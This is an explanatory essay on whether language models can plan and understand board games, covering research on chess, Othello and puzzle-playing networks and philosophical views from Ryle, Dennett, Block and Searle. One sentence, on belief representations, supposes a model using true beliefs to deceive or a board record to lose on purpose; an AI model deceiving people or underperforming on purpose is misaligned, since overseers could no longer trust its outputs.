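Take the noughts and crosses position in which X has to block, and number the squares from 1 to 9, row by row. A model that searches one move and one reply ahead could write this:

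```
Position: X O X / O O . / . X .    X can play 6, 7 or 9

X 6 -> X O X / O O X / . X .
   O 7 -> X O X / O O X / O X .    X wins next with 9    +1
   O 9 -> X O X / O O X / . X O    X 7 fills the board    0
   lowest: 0
X 7 -> X O X / O O . / X X .
   O 6 -> X O X / O O O / X X .    O has won             -1
   O 9 -> X O X / O O . / X X O    X 6 fills the board    0
   lowest: -1
X 9 -> X O X / O O . / . X X
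   O 6 -> X O X / O O O / . X X    O has won             -1
   O 7 -> X O X / O O . / O X X    X wins next with 6    +1
   lowest: -1

Highest of 0, -1 and -1: play 6
```

Each step here is easy. The model copies a board with one change, checks for a completed line, or picks the lowest or highest of a few numbers already in the text.

Suppose the model makes one copying mistake and writes the position after X plays 9 as "X O X / O X . / . X X", with an X in the centre instead of an O. On that board X has completed a diagonal, so the line scores +1. The last step then correctly picks the highest of 0, −1 and +1, and the model plays 9. On the real board, O then wins by taking square 6.

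Written search depends on how reliably a model can update a board, because small errors add up in a search just as they do along a single line of moves. The example already contains nine new positions, and a longer search gives the model more chances to make a mistake that changes the chosen move.

### One network in two kinds of search

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter network to do this very reliably. It learned only from text records of chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex, so it can't hold a conversation. Given a position and a move, it writes the new position. It can then list the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning after each, and name the best one. Game engines such as Stockfish produced the estimates in its training data.

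On chess puzzles, the network almost always updated the position correctly. On randomly generated boards that would never occur in a game, 99.6% of its updated positions were correct and 99.6% of its chosen moves were legal. At that rate, a search over four moves and four replies to each would get all 20 new positions right about 92% of the time.

The researchers first put the network inside a search program, which they call external search. The program repeats a short cycle:

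1. Starting from the current position, follow moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. Run the network to get that position, its legal moves and their estimated values.
3. Use the result to update the values of the moves that led there.

After a set number of these cycles, called simulations, the program picks a move. Search programs usually rely on separate code that implements the rules, but in chess this program got every position and every list of legal moves from the network.

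| Simulations per move | Estimated Elo in chess |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

The differences between the ratings are more informative than the ratings themselves, because Schultz and colleagues tied their scale to Stockfish's ratings in fast games and warn that the program with search is too slow to play at that speed. Search also helped in Connect Four, where even 100 simulations added 244 points, and in Hex, though for Hex the researchers had to use a game engine for the rules.

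In the second method, internal search, the network itself writes out the search. The researchers turned search trees into text, much like the example above, and trained the network further on them. The prompt specifies how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look. In a test on 5,980 positions, the network wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and it played better when the prompt specified a larger tree.

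In one published example, written reasoning changed the network's move. The network initially gave its highest value to a move to d6. After writing out its three best candidates and what could follow each, it chose a capture on g6, the only winning move.

The network generates future positions, evaluates them by the chance of winning, and chooses a move accordingly, which is most of what people mean by planning. But people designed the search procedure and used engine evaluations for the examples, so the network did not discover how to search by itself. Like the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained, it had trouble finishing games it was winning, so in the tests of internal search the researchers stopped each game once one side was far enough ahead.

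### Rules in words and rules in code

That network needed a large set of positions with engine evaluations for each game. Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, instead had a general language model with 4 billion parameters write down the rules of a game while learning to play it. At the start, they told the model only which actions were available. It wrote down what it predicted each action would lead to and chose the action with the best predicted result. Between games, it reviewed what had happened and revised its list of rules and a separate list of strategic advice. The researchers also trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding only wins.

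In one game of Minesweeper, four squares were still covered and three of them hid mines. The model used the numbers on neighbouring squares to predict that three of the choices would lose the game and the fourth would win it.

| Game | Success rate | Untrained model that was given the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper, 5×5 grid with 3 mines | 54% | 26% |
| Frozen Lake, 6×6 grid with 6 holes | 97% | 79% |
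| Sokoban, 6×6 grid with 1 box | 84% | not stated |

The model in the right-hand column lacked both written rules and reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing rules. A better comparison is between the full system and versions of it that lacked one part. In Minesweeper, a version without written rules hardly improved. A version that wrote its rules only once improved for a while and then got worse, so revising the rules seems to matter.

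A model trained only on Frozen Lake reached 47% in Minesweeper without further training, while still revising its written rules, which suggests that much of the gain was not specific to one game. The models may not have discovered the rules from nothing, because descriptions of Minesweeper are common on the internet and a model may recognize the game from a grid of numbers. The search is also shallow, since the system simulates only one action ahead.

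Another weakness of rules in words is that the model has to apply them correctly every time. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-Studio*, had a language model write the rules as a Python program instead. The model received recorded moments from an Atari game and a file describing the objects, the actions and the fixed layout, such as the position of walls. A computer then ran the program to preview each possible action, and a language model chose among the previews.

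In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze game with ladders, ropes and a patrolling skull, the program predicted the player's exact position for 48.7% of the actions the model chose. PoE-World, an earlier method that combines many small rules, was right for 0.3% in the same set-up. With Mind-Studio's previews, the player reached five of eight goals in order.

The previews were useful even though they were wrong more than half the time, perhaps because a prediction that is off by one pixel counts as wrong but may still be good enough for choosing an action. Mistakes also mattered less because the system went back to the last goal reached whenever the player died or got stuck. Like *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, the system didn't search through sequences of different actions. Each preview showed what would happen if the player held one action for eight frames, a small fraction of a second.

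### Where reinforcement learning stalled

Reinforcement learning made small models better at choosing buttons and at noughts and crosses, but it has had less success with chess. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. The models wrote their reasoning and then a move. One version of the training rewarded only the correct move. Another rewarded each move according to the chance of winning after it, as estimated by the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained.

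The graded reward usually worked better, and two of the models learned nothing with the all-or-nothing reward. But no model solved much more than 25–30% of the test puzzles, while a chess network rated 1800 solves 66.5%. Training two of the models on 1,000 examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 before the reinforcement learning made their reasoning more thorough but did not raise this limit.

Hwang and colleagues suspected that the models didn't know enough chess, so they gave the original models a position and one to five legal moves, and asked for the resulting position. All the models scored 0%. The test may have been harsh, because a position in FEN notation includes details such as move counters, and one wrong character could cause an otherwise correct board to be marked wrong. Still, a model that can't produce the next board can't write a useful search, however strongly training rewards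 good moves.

The models also depended on a list of legal moves in the prompt, and learned nothing useful without it. The list can also reveal which moves give check or checkmate. In one published example, a trained model chose the move that gave immediate checkmate, although it had written that the black king was in the centre when it was in the corner. The list showed that move as "Qg7#", where "#" is the standard sign for checkmate. When the researchers switched to a notation that gives only the start and end squares, the models did much worse. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this notation was rarer in the models' original training data, but it also leaves out the signs for check and checkmate.

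They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has and can't make up for missing knowledge of a game. The results fit this conclusion, but each run went through the training positions only about once, and the models date from 2024.

### Models that learned to write plans

Another approach is to train a model on finished plans. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B this way on two kinds of puzzle. In one, Blocksworld, a robot arm has to build a given stack of blocks by moving one block at a time. The arm must be empty to pick up a block, and the block must have nothing on top of it. The researchers compared three sources of training plans: the best plans that a conventional planning program found, random sequences of valid actions, and random sequences that never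 return to an earlier state.

They then tested each model on new puzzles of the same size and on larger ones. They also stopped the model partway through a plan and checked whether it gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one:

| Training plans | Solved, 3–5 blocks | Ranked all valid actions higher | Solved, 6 blocks | Solved, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
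| Random, no repeated states | 99% | 36% | 53% | 0% |
| Best plans | 100% | 9% | 59% | 6% |

All three models appear to plan very well on puzzles of a familiar size, but not on puzzles with more blocks, even though the rules for moving a block are the same. A program that searched using those rules might need more time for ten blocks, but its plans would still work.

A model can follow the rules without being able to plan. With six blocks, 72% of the plans produced by the model trained on random plans consisted entirely of valid actions, but none reached the goal.

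The model trained on the best plans ranked valid actions poorly, but the test is partly unfair because good plans leave out many valid actions. The same problem arose with the Othello network trained on championship games. Probes separated valid from invalid actions almost perfectly in all three models, even with six to ten blocks. They were much less accurate at reading which block was on top of which, and any plan for building a stack depends on that information. Emami and colleagues describe this as partial recovery of a world model. They did not alter the activations, so it is unknown whether the models use the information the probes found when writing a plan.

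They also trained versions that wrote out the state after each action, as in the noughts and crosses example. Most of the models did worse with this change. Of the Blocksworld models trained on random plans, the version that wrote out states reached the goal only 75% of the time and made a mistake about the state in 15% of its plans. More training data reversed much of this decline, so writing out each state need not do harm, but it helps only once a model can do it accurately.

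### What the language model adds to Queen

A small language model that lacks a reliable representation of the chessboard can be connected to a network that has one. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built a system called Queen by joining a 3-billion-parameter language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero. Leela's network processes the position, and added layers let the language model use that network's activations while generating text.

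The researchers first trained these layers to answer questions about the board, including what it would look like after up to eight more moves. The system correctly answered 99.97% of questions about where the pieces would be and 96% of questions about the moves, captures and checks available in those positions. They then trained it on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Seven rounds of further training followed. In each, Queen analysed the positions after its three most promising moves, another language model combined the analyses, and Queen learned to write the combined version directly. The researchers used Stockfish to filter out results that were no improvement.

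Over the seven rounds, Queen's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster on Lichess. On the same scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071, both with high reasoning. GPT-6 Astra was not in the comparison. Each rating is based on only 32 games.

Bhaskar and colleagues also report a rating of 514 without Leela's network, but this isn't comparable with 2697 because they removed the network from the early version, rated 1782, and gave the language model a written list of the pieces instead. The 514 is probably the bottom of the scale, since they give the same figure for another model that lost all 32 of its games. The puzzle results are more informative. The early version avoided a mistake on the first move in 73.9% of puzzles, compared with 9.7% without Leela's network. When the researchers kept the network but skipped the questions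 about the board, the figure was 1.3%. So the language model needs Leela's network and also has to learn how to read it.

Leela's network plays better on its own than Queen does, so Queen's main addition is the explanation. But Queen doesn't simply copy Leela's moves. In 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves, it chose a different move from Leela 54% of the time. This doesn't show that Queen had better reasons, since choosing a different move in such positions makes almost no difference.

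Queen doesn't seem to choose its move by writing the explanation, either. In the published examples, it names the best move before it discusses any alternative, so the written comparison can't have determined the choice. The comparison took place during training, and Queen learned to reproduce its result. The explanations can also get simple facts wrong. One places a black knight on f8 and calls this its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. When GPT-5.6 Sol graded explanations on their use of chess concepts, it gave Queen's 2.76 out of 5 and its own 3.61.

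### The network or the whole system

These systems divide the work in different ways:

| System | What produces the future positions | What chooses the move |
|---|---|---|
| Schultz and colleagues, external search | The network | A search program |
| Schultz and colleagues, internal search | The network, in text | The network |
| *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* | The language model, in words | The language model |
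| *Mind-Studio* | A program that a language model wrote | A language model |

Some researchers hold that a language model can't plan alone, but that a system combining it with other components can. Kambhampati and colleagues state this view in the title of a 2024 paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, which Emami and colleagues cite.

In chess experiments by Schultz and colleagues, the network accounted for nearly all of the playing strength, but the search program did most of what "planning" usually refers to, such as deciding which line to examine next. A basic search program that used random play instead of the network had an estimated rating of 805, with 100 simulations per move. The network alone was rated 2923, and adding search raised that to 2988. These ratings measure playing strength rather than planning, and the network owes much of its strength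 to evaluations that engines had already computed by search.

A common reply is that people also plan with aids. Someone who plays chess by post may move the pieces on a board and take notes on each line, but we wouldn't say that the board or the notebook did the planning. This is a good argument for internal search, because the network works out and writes down every position and value in the text.

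The notebook argument is weaker for external search because a search program, unlike a notebook, selects which positions the model evaluates and then picks the move. *Mind-Studio* is an intermediate case. Its program resembles Kelvin's tide predictor, except that a language model wrote the program and a language model chooses what to do with the result.

Unlike the network that writes its own search, a person with a notebook decides when a position needs analysis and how to analyze it. The network follows a format from its training, and the prompt sets the size of the search. General reasoning models have more freedom in what they write, but none of these experiments examined how they search.

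Internal search is still a counterexample to at least the general form of thomastjeffery's claim. A language model updated a board, worked out where several moves led, and changed its choice to the one that won. If only what happens within a single pass counted as the model's own planning, then a person who can find a winning line only by moving the pieces around on a board wouldn't be planning either.

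## When does a model count as understanding a game?

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle separates knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. One of his examples is a boy learning chess. If the boy can only recite the rules, he doesn't know how to play. He does know how if he normally makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent makes one, even if he can't recite the rules. Ryle adds that the boy could have learned this by watching games, without hearing anyone state a rule.

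In the Hacker News thread, thomastjeffery accepted that Othello-GPT has a model of the game but denied that it could use the model. That sounds like "knowing that" without "knowing how". By Ryle's standard for chess, the network trained on random games is closer to knowing how without knowing that. It gives illegal moves a very low probability, and its top move is almost never illegal, but it can't state a rule or object to an illegal move because its vocabulary consists of 60 squares. General language models fall short in both ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed a piece's legal moves almost perfectly but solved few chess puzzles, while a small model that Nagar and Tan trained completed a winning row but gave a false reason for the move.

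Ryle also argued that intelligent action doesn't always need a plan. People can plan well or badly. If an act were intelligent only when intelligent planning came before it, that planning would need intelligent planning before it, and so on without end. So prior planning can't be what makes every act intelligent, though people may still need to look ahead to be good at Othello.

Ryle's remarks about spectators are less favourable to the network. A spectator who can't play chess sees the moves as clearly as one who can, but can't tell the clever ones from the stupid ones. Ryle concludes that understanding a skilled performance takes some of the same skill. A network trained on random games should give every legal move about the same probability, so its output doesn't distinguish clever moves from stupid ones. By this standard, it understands which moves are legal but nothing about playing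 well.

### When activations represent the board

Both sides in the thread took it for granted that the network had a model of the board. Philosophers have tried to say what that requires. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property of its input:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
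- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding takes these criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. Many machine-learning researchers use a looser standard and call any intermediate activation a representation. Othello-GPT meets both the information criterion and the use criterion. The one-layer network that Hazineh and colleagues trained meets the information criterion, since a probe could read the board from it. But editing its record of the board didn't change its predictions accordingly, so there is no evidence that it meets the use criterion.

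Harding holds that a network always uses a representation for a particular task, so both sides in the thread could be right. Othello-GPT uses its record to predict legal moves, but it may still be unable to use that record to win. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to making the task part of the definition, because this makes claims about representation less general. On that view, whether the network represents the board is a separate question from what purposes the representation serves. Either way, anyone who claims that the network can or can't use its model still has to specify the task.

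The misrepresentation criterion helps to explain errors. If the network's record of the board shows a disc in the wrong colour, and the network predicts moves that would be legal only if the record were correct, the error comes from the record. When adversarial sequences led a similar network to predict an illegal move even though its record was largely correct, the error came from how the network used the record.

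The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises the difficulty that a state must be able to be wrong by its own standard, not just an outsider's, to really represent something. A language model that predicts the next token well seems to do nothing wrong by its own standard, whatever a researcher finds in its activations.

One answer is based on how the model was trained. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites an argument by Mollo and Millière that training selects internal states for their effects and so gives them a function, which they can fail to perform. The standard for whether a state is correct therefore comes from the network's training rather than from an outside observer. In Othello-GPT, training favoured a correct record of the discs because a wrong one led to bad predictions.

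This works less well for a disc whose colour doesn't affect any prediction, because training never penalized mistakes about it. The Othello network that Vafa and colleagues trained to write out the board often wrote a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. *Representation in large language models* gives a related reason to drop the misrepresentation criterion altogether, which is that a mostly inaccurate representation can still let a model succeed reliably at a particular task.

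### When a record counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for more than Harding does, because they want to know when a model has something like a belief. They look for an internal state that marks claims as true or false and guides what the model writes. Othello-GPT has no sentences, but one can treat each recorded square as a claim, such as "the disc on E5 is mine", and see how the network trained on random games does on their four requirements:

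| Requirement | What it asks for | Othello-GPT's record of the board |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly true claims where the model should know the answer | Over 99% of squares correct |
| Coherence | Claims that fit together, however one phrases them | Good across different orders of moves, but no way to combine claims |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding claims on every subject | Works on both players' turns, but there is only one subject |
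| Use | Claims that guide the output as beliefs should | Edits to the record change the predicted moves |

A probe can be accurate without detecting what it was trained to detect. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that other researchers had trained to read a model's beliefs from sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. Garg's comparison revealed a similar problem in Othello, where a linear probe for black and white did no better than a summary of who had placed each disc.

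Coherence includes giving the same answer when two sentences describe the same state of affairs. The nearest equivalent in Othello is two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and the network's predictions after such lists almost always agree. This agreement is evidence about the network's output and only indirectly about its record of the board. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the same method to work for logical combinations of claims, but Othello-GPT has no way to express "E5 is black and D5 is white".

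Whether Othello-GPT represents the board uniformly depends on how we label the discs. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if a model stores truth along one direction but flips the direction for some subjects, it is using a different code for them. If we label discs "black" and "white", the direction in Othello-GPT flips every turn, because a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. The same direction works on every turn if we use the labels "mine" and "yours" instead. Saying the network believes E5 is "mine" therefore fits its activations better than saying it believes E5 is black.

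It is easier to test whether a model uses its representation in Othello than to test use for beliefs in general. If someone changes the colour of a disc in the network's record of the board, the rules determine which predictions should change. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that for a general model, the right change depends on what the model is trying to do, since true beliefs are useful both for telling the truth and for deceiving. Likewise, a record of the board is useful for winning, for losing on purpose, and for predicting random moves. So if a network fails to win, its record may still be belief-like.

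Planning is not among the four requirements. Herrmann and Levinstein state that language models don't plan over the long term, a more natural claim in 2024 than now. Even so, they leave open whether the models have beliefs. They also reject the argument that a system trained only to predict text can't track the truth. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth in many matters because doing so helped them reproduce.

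### Kinds of understanding

Understanding seems to involve more than a collection of correct beliefs. Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea, common among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. They distinguish three kinds of understanding and describe the mechanism that each needs in a network:

| Kind | What the model connects | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | A feature, usually a direction in the activations |
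| State-of-the-world | Things and the facts about them | Links between features, or a record that the model updates |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A compact circuit that computes the rule |

Their example of conceptual understanding is a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. For principled understanding, they use a small network that learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. The network first memorized the sums in its training data. After much more training, it began to solve almost all the others too. Researchers found that it had replaced the memorized sums with a single procedure that treats numbers as angles on a circle, where totals above 112 wrap around.

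Beckmann and Queloz place Othello-GPT in the middle category because it updates its record of the board during a game. They note that the board is a small, closed world, and that the network seems to rely on the record less towards the end of a game. Principled understanding of Othello would require something like the circle, a compact procedure for finding trapped discs anywhere on the board. Many of the network's neurons follow rules about only a few squares, which suggests that it finds legal moves in a more piecemeal way, and nobody has fully explained how it flips discs. Beckmann and Queloz think that language models normally combine good mechanisms with crude shortcuts. A correct answer alone therefore doesn't show which of them produced it.

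Beckmann and Queloz also discuss a sceptical comparison with climate models. A suitable program could find jet streams in a climate model's numbers, although no variable stands for a jet stream, and nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a linear probe can read Othello-GPT's record of the board, that the record's layout resembles the board, and that changing the record changes the predicted moves. The third point is the best evidence, since the first two could also be true of a record that had no effect on the predictions. But it supports the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board more than the claim that it understands the board. Shifting the jet stream in a climate model would shift the simulated storms too, so anyone who credits Othello-GPT with understanding for this reason has to consider crediting the climate model as well.

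Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, is willing to set the bar about that low. On his account, an agent understands a property of some system under four conditions:

1. The agent contains an adequate model of the system.
2. The model tracks the property without memorizing it.
3. Stable connections link the parts of the model to the system.
4. The agent can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

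The agent can be a person, a network together with the code around it, or an organization. To test for memorization, Freeborn suggests changing details that shouldn't matter and checking whether the predictions stay the same. In Othello, one such change is to reach the same board through a different order of moves. The network trained on random games passes that test.

Under the last condition, Freeborn doesn't count a probe that an investigator adds afterwards as part of the system's own ability. The Othello-GPT network trained on random games derives the legal moves by itself, so it can understand which moves are legal. But it has no output that reports who has more discs, so it would not understand who is winning in Freeborn's sense, even if a probe could calculate the score from its activations.

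Overall, he concludes that deep learning systems often understand, but in a fractured way. They track real regularities using many mechanisms that each work locally, and seldom using a few general principles. The neurons in Othello-GPT fit this description well.

In *From Task Structures to World Models* (2024), Yildirim and Paul draw a distinction closer to the critic's. They credit language models with instrumental knowledge, which is a set of abilities, and contrast it with people's worldly knowledge, which draws on structured models of the world. A language model may acquire some worldly knowledge if its tasks make a world model worth the resources it requires. The taxi network trained on shortest paths illustrates how far the two kinds of knowledge can differ. It found routes well but did worse when random detours were added, so it had a useful ability without much of a map.

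None of these accounts makes planning a condition of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz come closest, because they hold that understanding helps an agent cope with new situations and predict what would happen if things were different. A planner needs such predictions too, along with a goal and a way to choose between the predicted outcomes. Freeborn requires the agent to derive predictions from an adequate model rather than from memorized cases, but doesn't require it to use them to make choices. Yildirim and Paul treat planning as one of the things a world model makes possible.

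### A table that plays perfectly

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, gave a reason to consider a network's internal workings even if it plays well. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length and answers by looking up the conversation so far. The machine could talk as well as a person, but Block held that it would have no intelligence of its own and would only pass on the intelligence of the people who wrote the replies. Beckmann and Queloz note that sceptics think of language models as something close to this machine.

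Nobody could build Block's machine, but a similar one for noughts and crosses would be easy to build. Players can reach 4,520 unfinished positions, and someone could run minimax once on each and store the best move in a table. A program that only looked up its moves in this table would never lose, although it would compute nothing about the game while playing.

Freeborn's account explains what the table lacks. It compares the length of a list of facts, *L*(*D*), with the length of a rule, *L*(*H*), plus whatever one must add to recover the facts from the rule, *L*(*D* | *H*). The rule captures a real pattern only if

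*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*)

A table that lists a move for every position doesn't compress those moves, but a program that calculates them can. In noughts and crosses, the difference in size is small. Each move is one of nine squares and takes about 3.2 bits to store, so the moves fit into less than two kilobytes, and a minimax program isn't much shorter. Othello has roughly 10²⁸ positions, so the table would be impossibly large, while the program would hardly grow. Othello-GPT has only 25.3 million parameters, so it can't be a table of whole positions, though it could contain many small tables for parts of the board.

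A behaviourist, who explains intelligence by what someone does or would do, could reply to Block that a machine which responded properly in every circumstance would be intelligent, however oddly it worked inside. Another reply is that the tests have been too narrow. Ryle, whom philosophers often count as a behaviourist, describes a drunk chess player who happens to make a brilliant move. Without needing to look inside his head, the spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves make no sense, if he wouldn't repeat the move in a similar position, and if he can't explain it. A similar test would be to announce that three in a row now loses. The table would keep making its old moves, while minimax would only need to score finished games differently.

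Block can answer that a larger table could also store replies for the new rule, and for any other finite set of tests. A behaviourist can reply that no such table exists in practice for a complex game, so good play under enough varied conditions is strong evidence of something better than a table. It is hard to know when the conditions are varied enough, especially if nobody outside the company that trained the model can inspect its training data.

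This difficulty is smaller for functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and how it affects other states and behaviour. The table has no state with the role of a belief about one square, and changing an entry changes only the reply to one position. If one square is changed in minimax's record of the board, its evaluations of all the moves change in line with the rules. Edits to Othello-GPT's record have the same kind of effect as edits to minimax's.

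Li made the same point in 2023 with a story that Beckmann and Queloz retell. A crow sits outside a window where two friends play Othello and call out their moves. After many games, it starts to call out legal moves. The friends assume it is copying sounds until they find seeds on its perch, arranged like the discs on the board. When they move some of the seeds, the crow's next call is legal only on the changed board. Mimicry could explain the calls alone, but the response to the moved seeds is very hard to explain that way.

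### Planning and understanding come apart

A system can understand something without planning. In one of Freeborn's examples, a student uses an equation to predict how many nuclei in a radioactive sample will remain after a given time. The student understands something about the decay, but there is nothing to choose and so nothing to plan. Similarly, an Othello referee who can say whether any move is legal, and why, understands the rules, even if the referee can't picture any position except the one on the board.

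Freeborn's chess grandmaster is a less clear case. Grandmasters rely more on recognizing patterns than on working through the tree of possible moves, and Freeborn counts this as tacit understanding, which a person can't fully put into words. But grandmasters also look a few moves ahead, so they don't show that anyone can understand chess strategy without planning.

The converse inference, that a system which plans must understand the game, fails because a planner can have the wrong rules. Suppose a minimax program for noughts and crosses has only columns and diagonals in its list of winning lines, and take the familiar position with X to move:

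```
X O X
O O .
. X .
```

The program doesn't detect that O is about to complete the middle row. It searches every continuation correctly by its own rules and finds that each of the three moves leads to a draw if both sides play well, so it rates the block no higher than the other two. If it breaks ties at random, it loses two games in three against an opponent who never misses a win, just like the network that predicts random play. Despite its correct search, the program doesn't understand how a player wins at noughts and crosses.

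One could object that it understands the game partly, since it has five of the eight winning lines. That is reasonable, but the same is true of other programs that have different parts:

| Program for noughts and crosses | Never loses | Identifies every legal move | Compares where moves lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of stored replies | Yes | No, only one per position | No |
| Perfect predictor of random play | No | Yes | No |
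| Minimax without the rows | No | No, it plays on after a completed row | Yes, by the wrong rules |
| Minimax with all the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last program does best in every column, but the other three don't fall into a single order, as they should if understanding were one quantity with a threshold. Of these three, the table is the best opponent, the predictor is the best referee, and minimax without the rows is the easiest to repair, since adding three lines to its list would make it play perfectly. Whether Othello-GPT understands Othello also depends on which part of the game is meant: the legal moves, the score or how to win.

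## Is it a mistake to describe a language model as a player?

In the Hacker News thread, thomastjeffery objected to personification. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had defended a form of it decades earlier, with a chess computer as his main example. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict what such a computer will do:

- From the physical stance, one applies the laws of nature to the machine's parts. This would take forever for a chess move, but it is how we know that nothing will happen if the machine isn't plugged in.
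- From the design stance, one follows the program's instructions and assumes that every part works as intended.
- From the intentional stance, one assumes that the machine has certain goals and information, works out the most rational move, and predicts that move.

Dennett thought the best chess computers of his day were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program. An opponent's best hope, he thought, was to treat the machine like an intelligent human and ask which move would be rational. It made no difference to him whether the computer "really" has beliefs and desires, because speaking of stored information and specified goals instead gives the same predictions. One can also switch stances at will, and someone repairing the machine should.

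But he did require more than storage. Someone who owns an encyclopedia in a language they can't read has its information only in a weak sense, which doesn't help predict what they will do. The board record in Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer Othello network was similarly no guide to the network's moves.

### Predicting moves from a goal

Dennett's test is whether attributing a goal predicts behaviour better than the alternatives. We can try this on the noughts and crosses position in which X has to block. Suppose one observer assumes that a program wants to win, and gives the block a probability of 98% and each losing move 1%. Another assumes that the program has no preference among legal moves. A third assumes that it plays like people who block 60% of the time. The table gives the average penalty, −log *p*, for each forecast of each program's moves, so lower is better:

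| Forecast | Predictor of random play | Predictor of 60% blockers | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to win | 3.08 | 1.85 | 0.02 |
| It has no preference | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| It plays like those people | 1.24 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

Assuming that minimax wants to win lets us predict its moves very well, but the same assumption fails badly for the predictor of random play. Saying that this predictor "wants" to move legally adds nothing to the statement that it gives every legal move the same probability.

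If a model that imitates people picks each move as often as people do, assuming that it wants to win predicts its moves worse than assuming it has no preference. If it always plays its most probable move, assuming that it wants to win predicts its move correctly every time, at least in this position. Unfamiliar positions better distinguish a predictor of people from a player that wants to win. After 20 random moves, Karvonen's larger chess network played below its ability, which fits the first description better.

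The attribution usually works for Leela, because Leela learned from a search for winning moves. It fails on the puzzles where late layers override a winning sacrifice. Dennett expected such failures, because a prediction from the intentional stance is based on the assumption that the system is well designed, so it fails where the design is weak.

The stance can help us predict a program's moves, but it can't show us whether the program chooses them by planning. By assuming "it wants to win", we could also predict the moves of a stored table of perfect replies, like the one modelled on Block's machine, even though the table doesn't compare any moves.

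### The chess room

The philosopher John Searle argued that even a program that searches for winning moves doesn't play chess. He made the argument in The New York Review of Books in 1999, in a review of a book in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil discussed Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov.

Searle imagines a man who doesn't know chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass him symbols that represent chess positions, though he doesn't know this. He uses the book to work out which symbols to pass back. If the book is good enough, he wins, and the people outside conclude that he understands chess. But he doesn't, and Searle argues that a computer running the same program doesn't either, because it has nothing that the man lacks.

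Searle says Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, typically to a depth of twelve moves, scored them using about 8,000 factors, and chose the move that led to the best score. That is planning by any definition used in computer science. Searle and thomastjeffery object to different things. An experiment could refute thomastjeffery's claim that a language model can't choose a winning strategy. Searle grants, for the sake of argument, that computers will do everything Kurzweil predicts, but denies that this makes them conscious or gives them any understanding. He even accepts calling a chess machine more intelligent than Kasparov, if that means only that it gets better results.

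The usual reply is that any understanding would belong to the man, the book and his notes together, since the man alone does only the work of a processor. Searle's answer is that the man could memorize the book, do everything in his head, and still not know what chess is.

Searle also says that, as far as the computer is concerned, its symbols could represent baseball plays or dance steps. A small example shows how far this is true. Two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is noughts and crosses in disguise, because the winning triples are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals of the square on the left:

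```
    2 7 6        X O X
    9 5 1        O O .
    4 3 8        . X .
```

In the position on the right, O holds 7, 9 and 5, so X has to take 1. A minimax program would make the same choices in both games, and Searle is right that nothing inside it determines which one it is playing. But its symbols fit only games with this structure, and in every such game the program finds the move that avoids the loss. This is enough to show that it can plan, whether or not it knows what noughts and crosses is.

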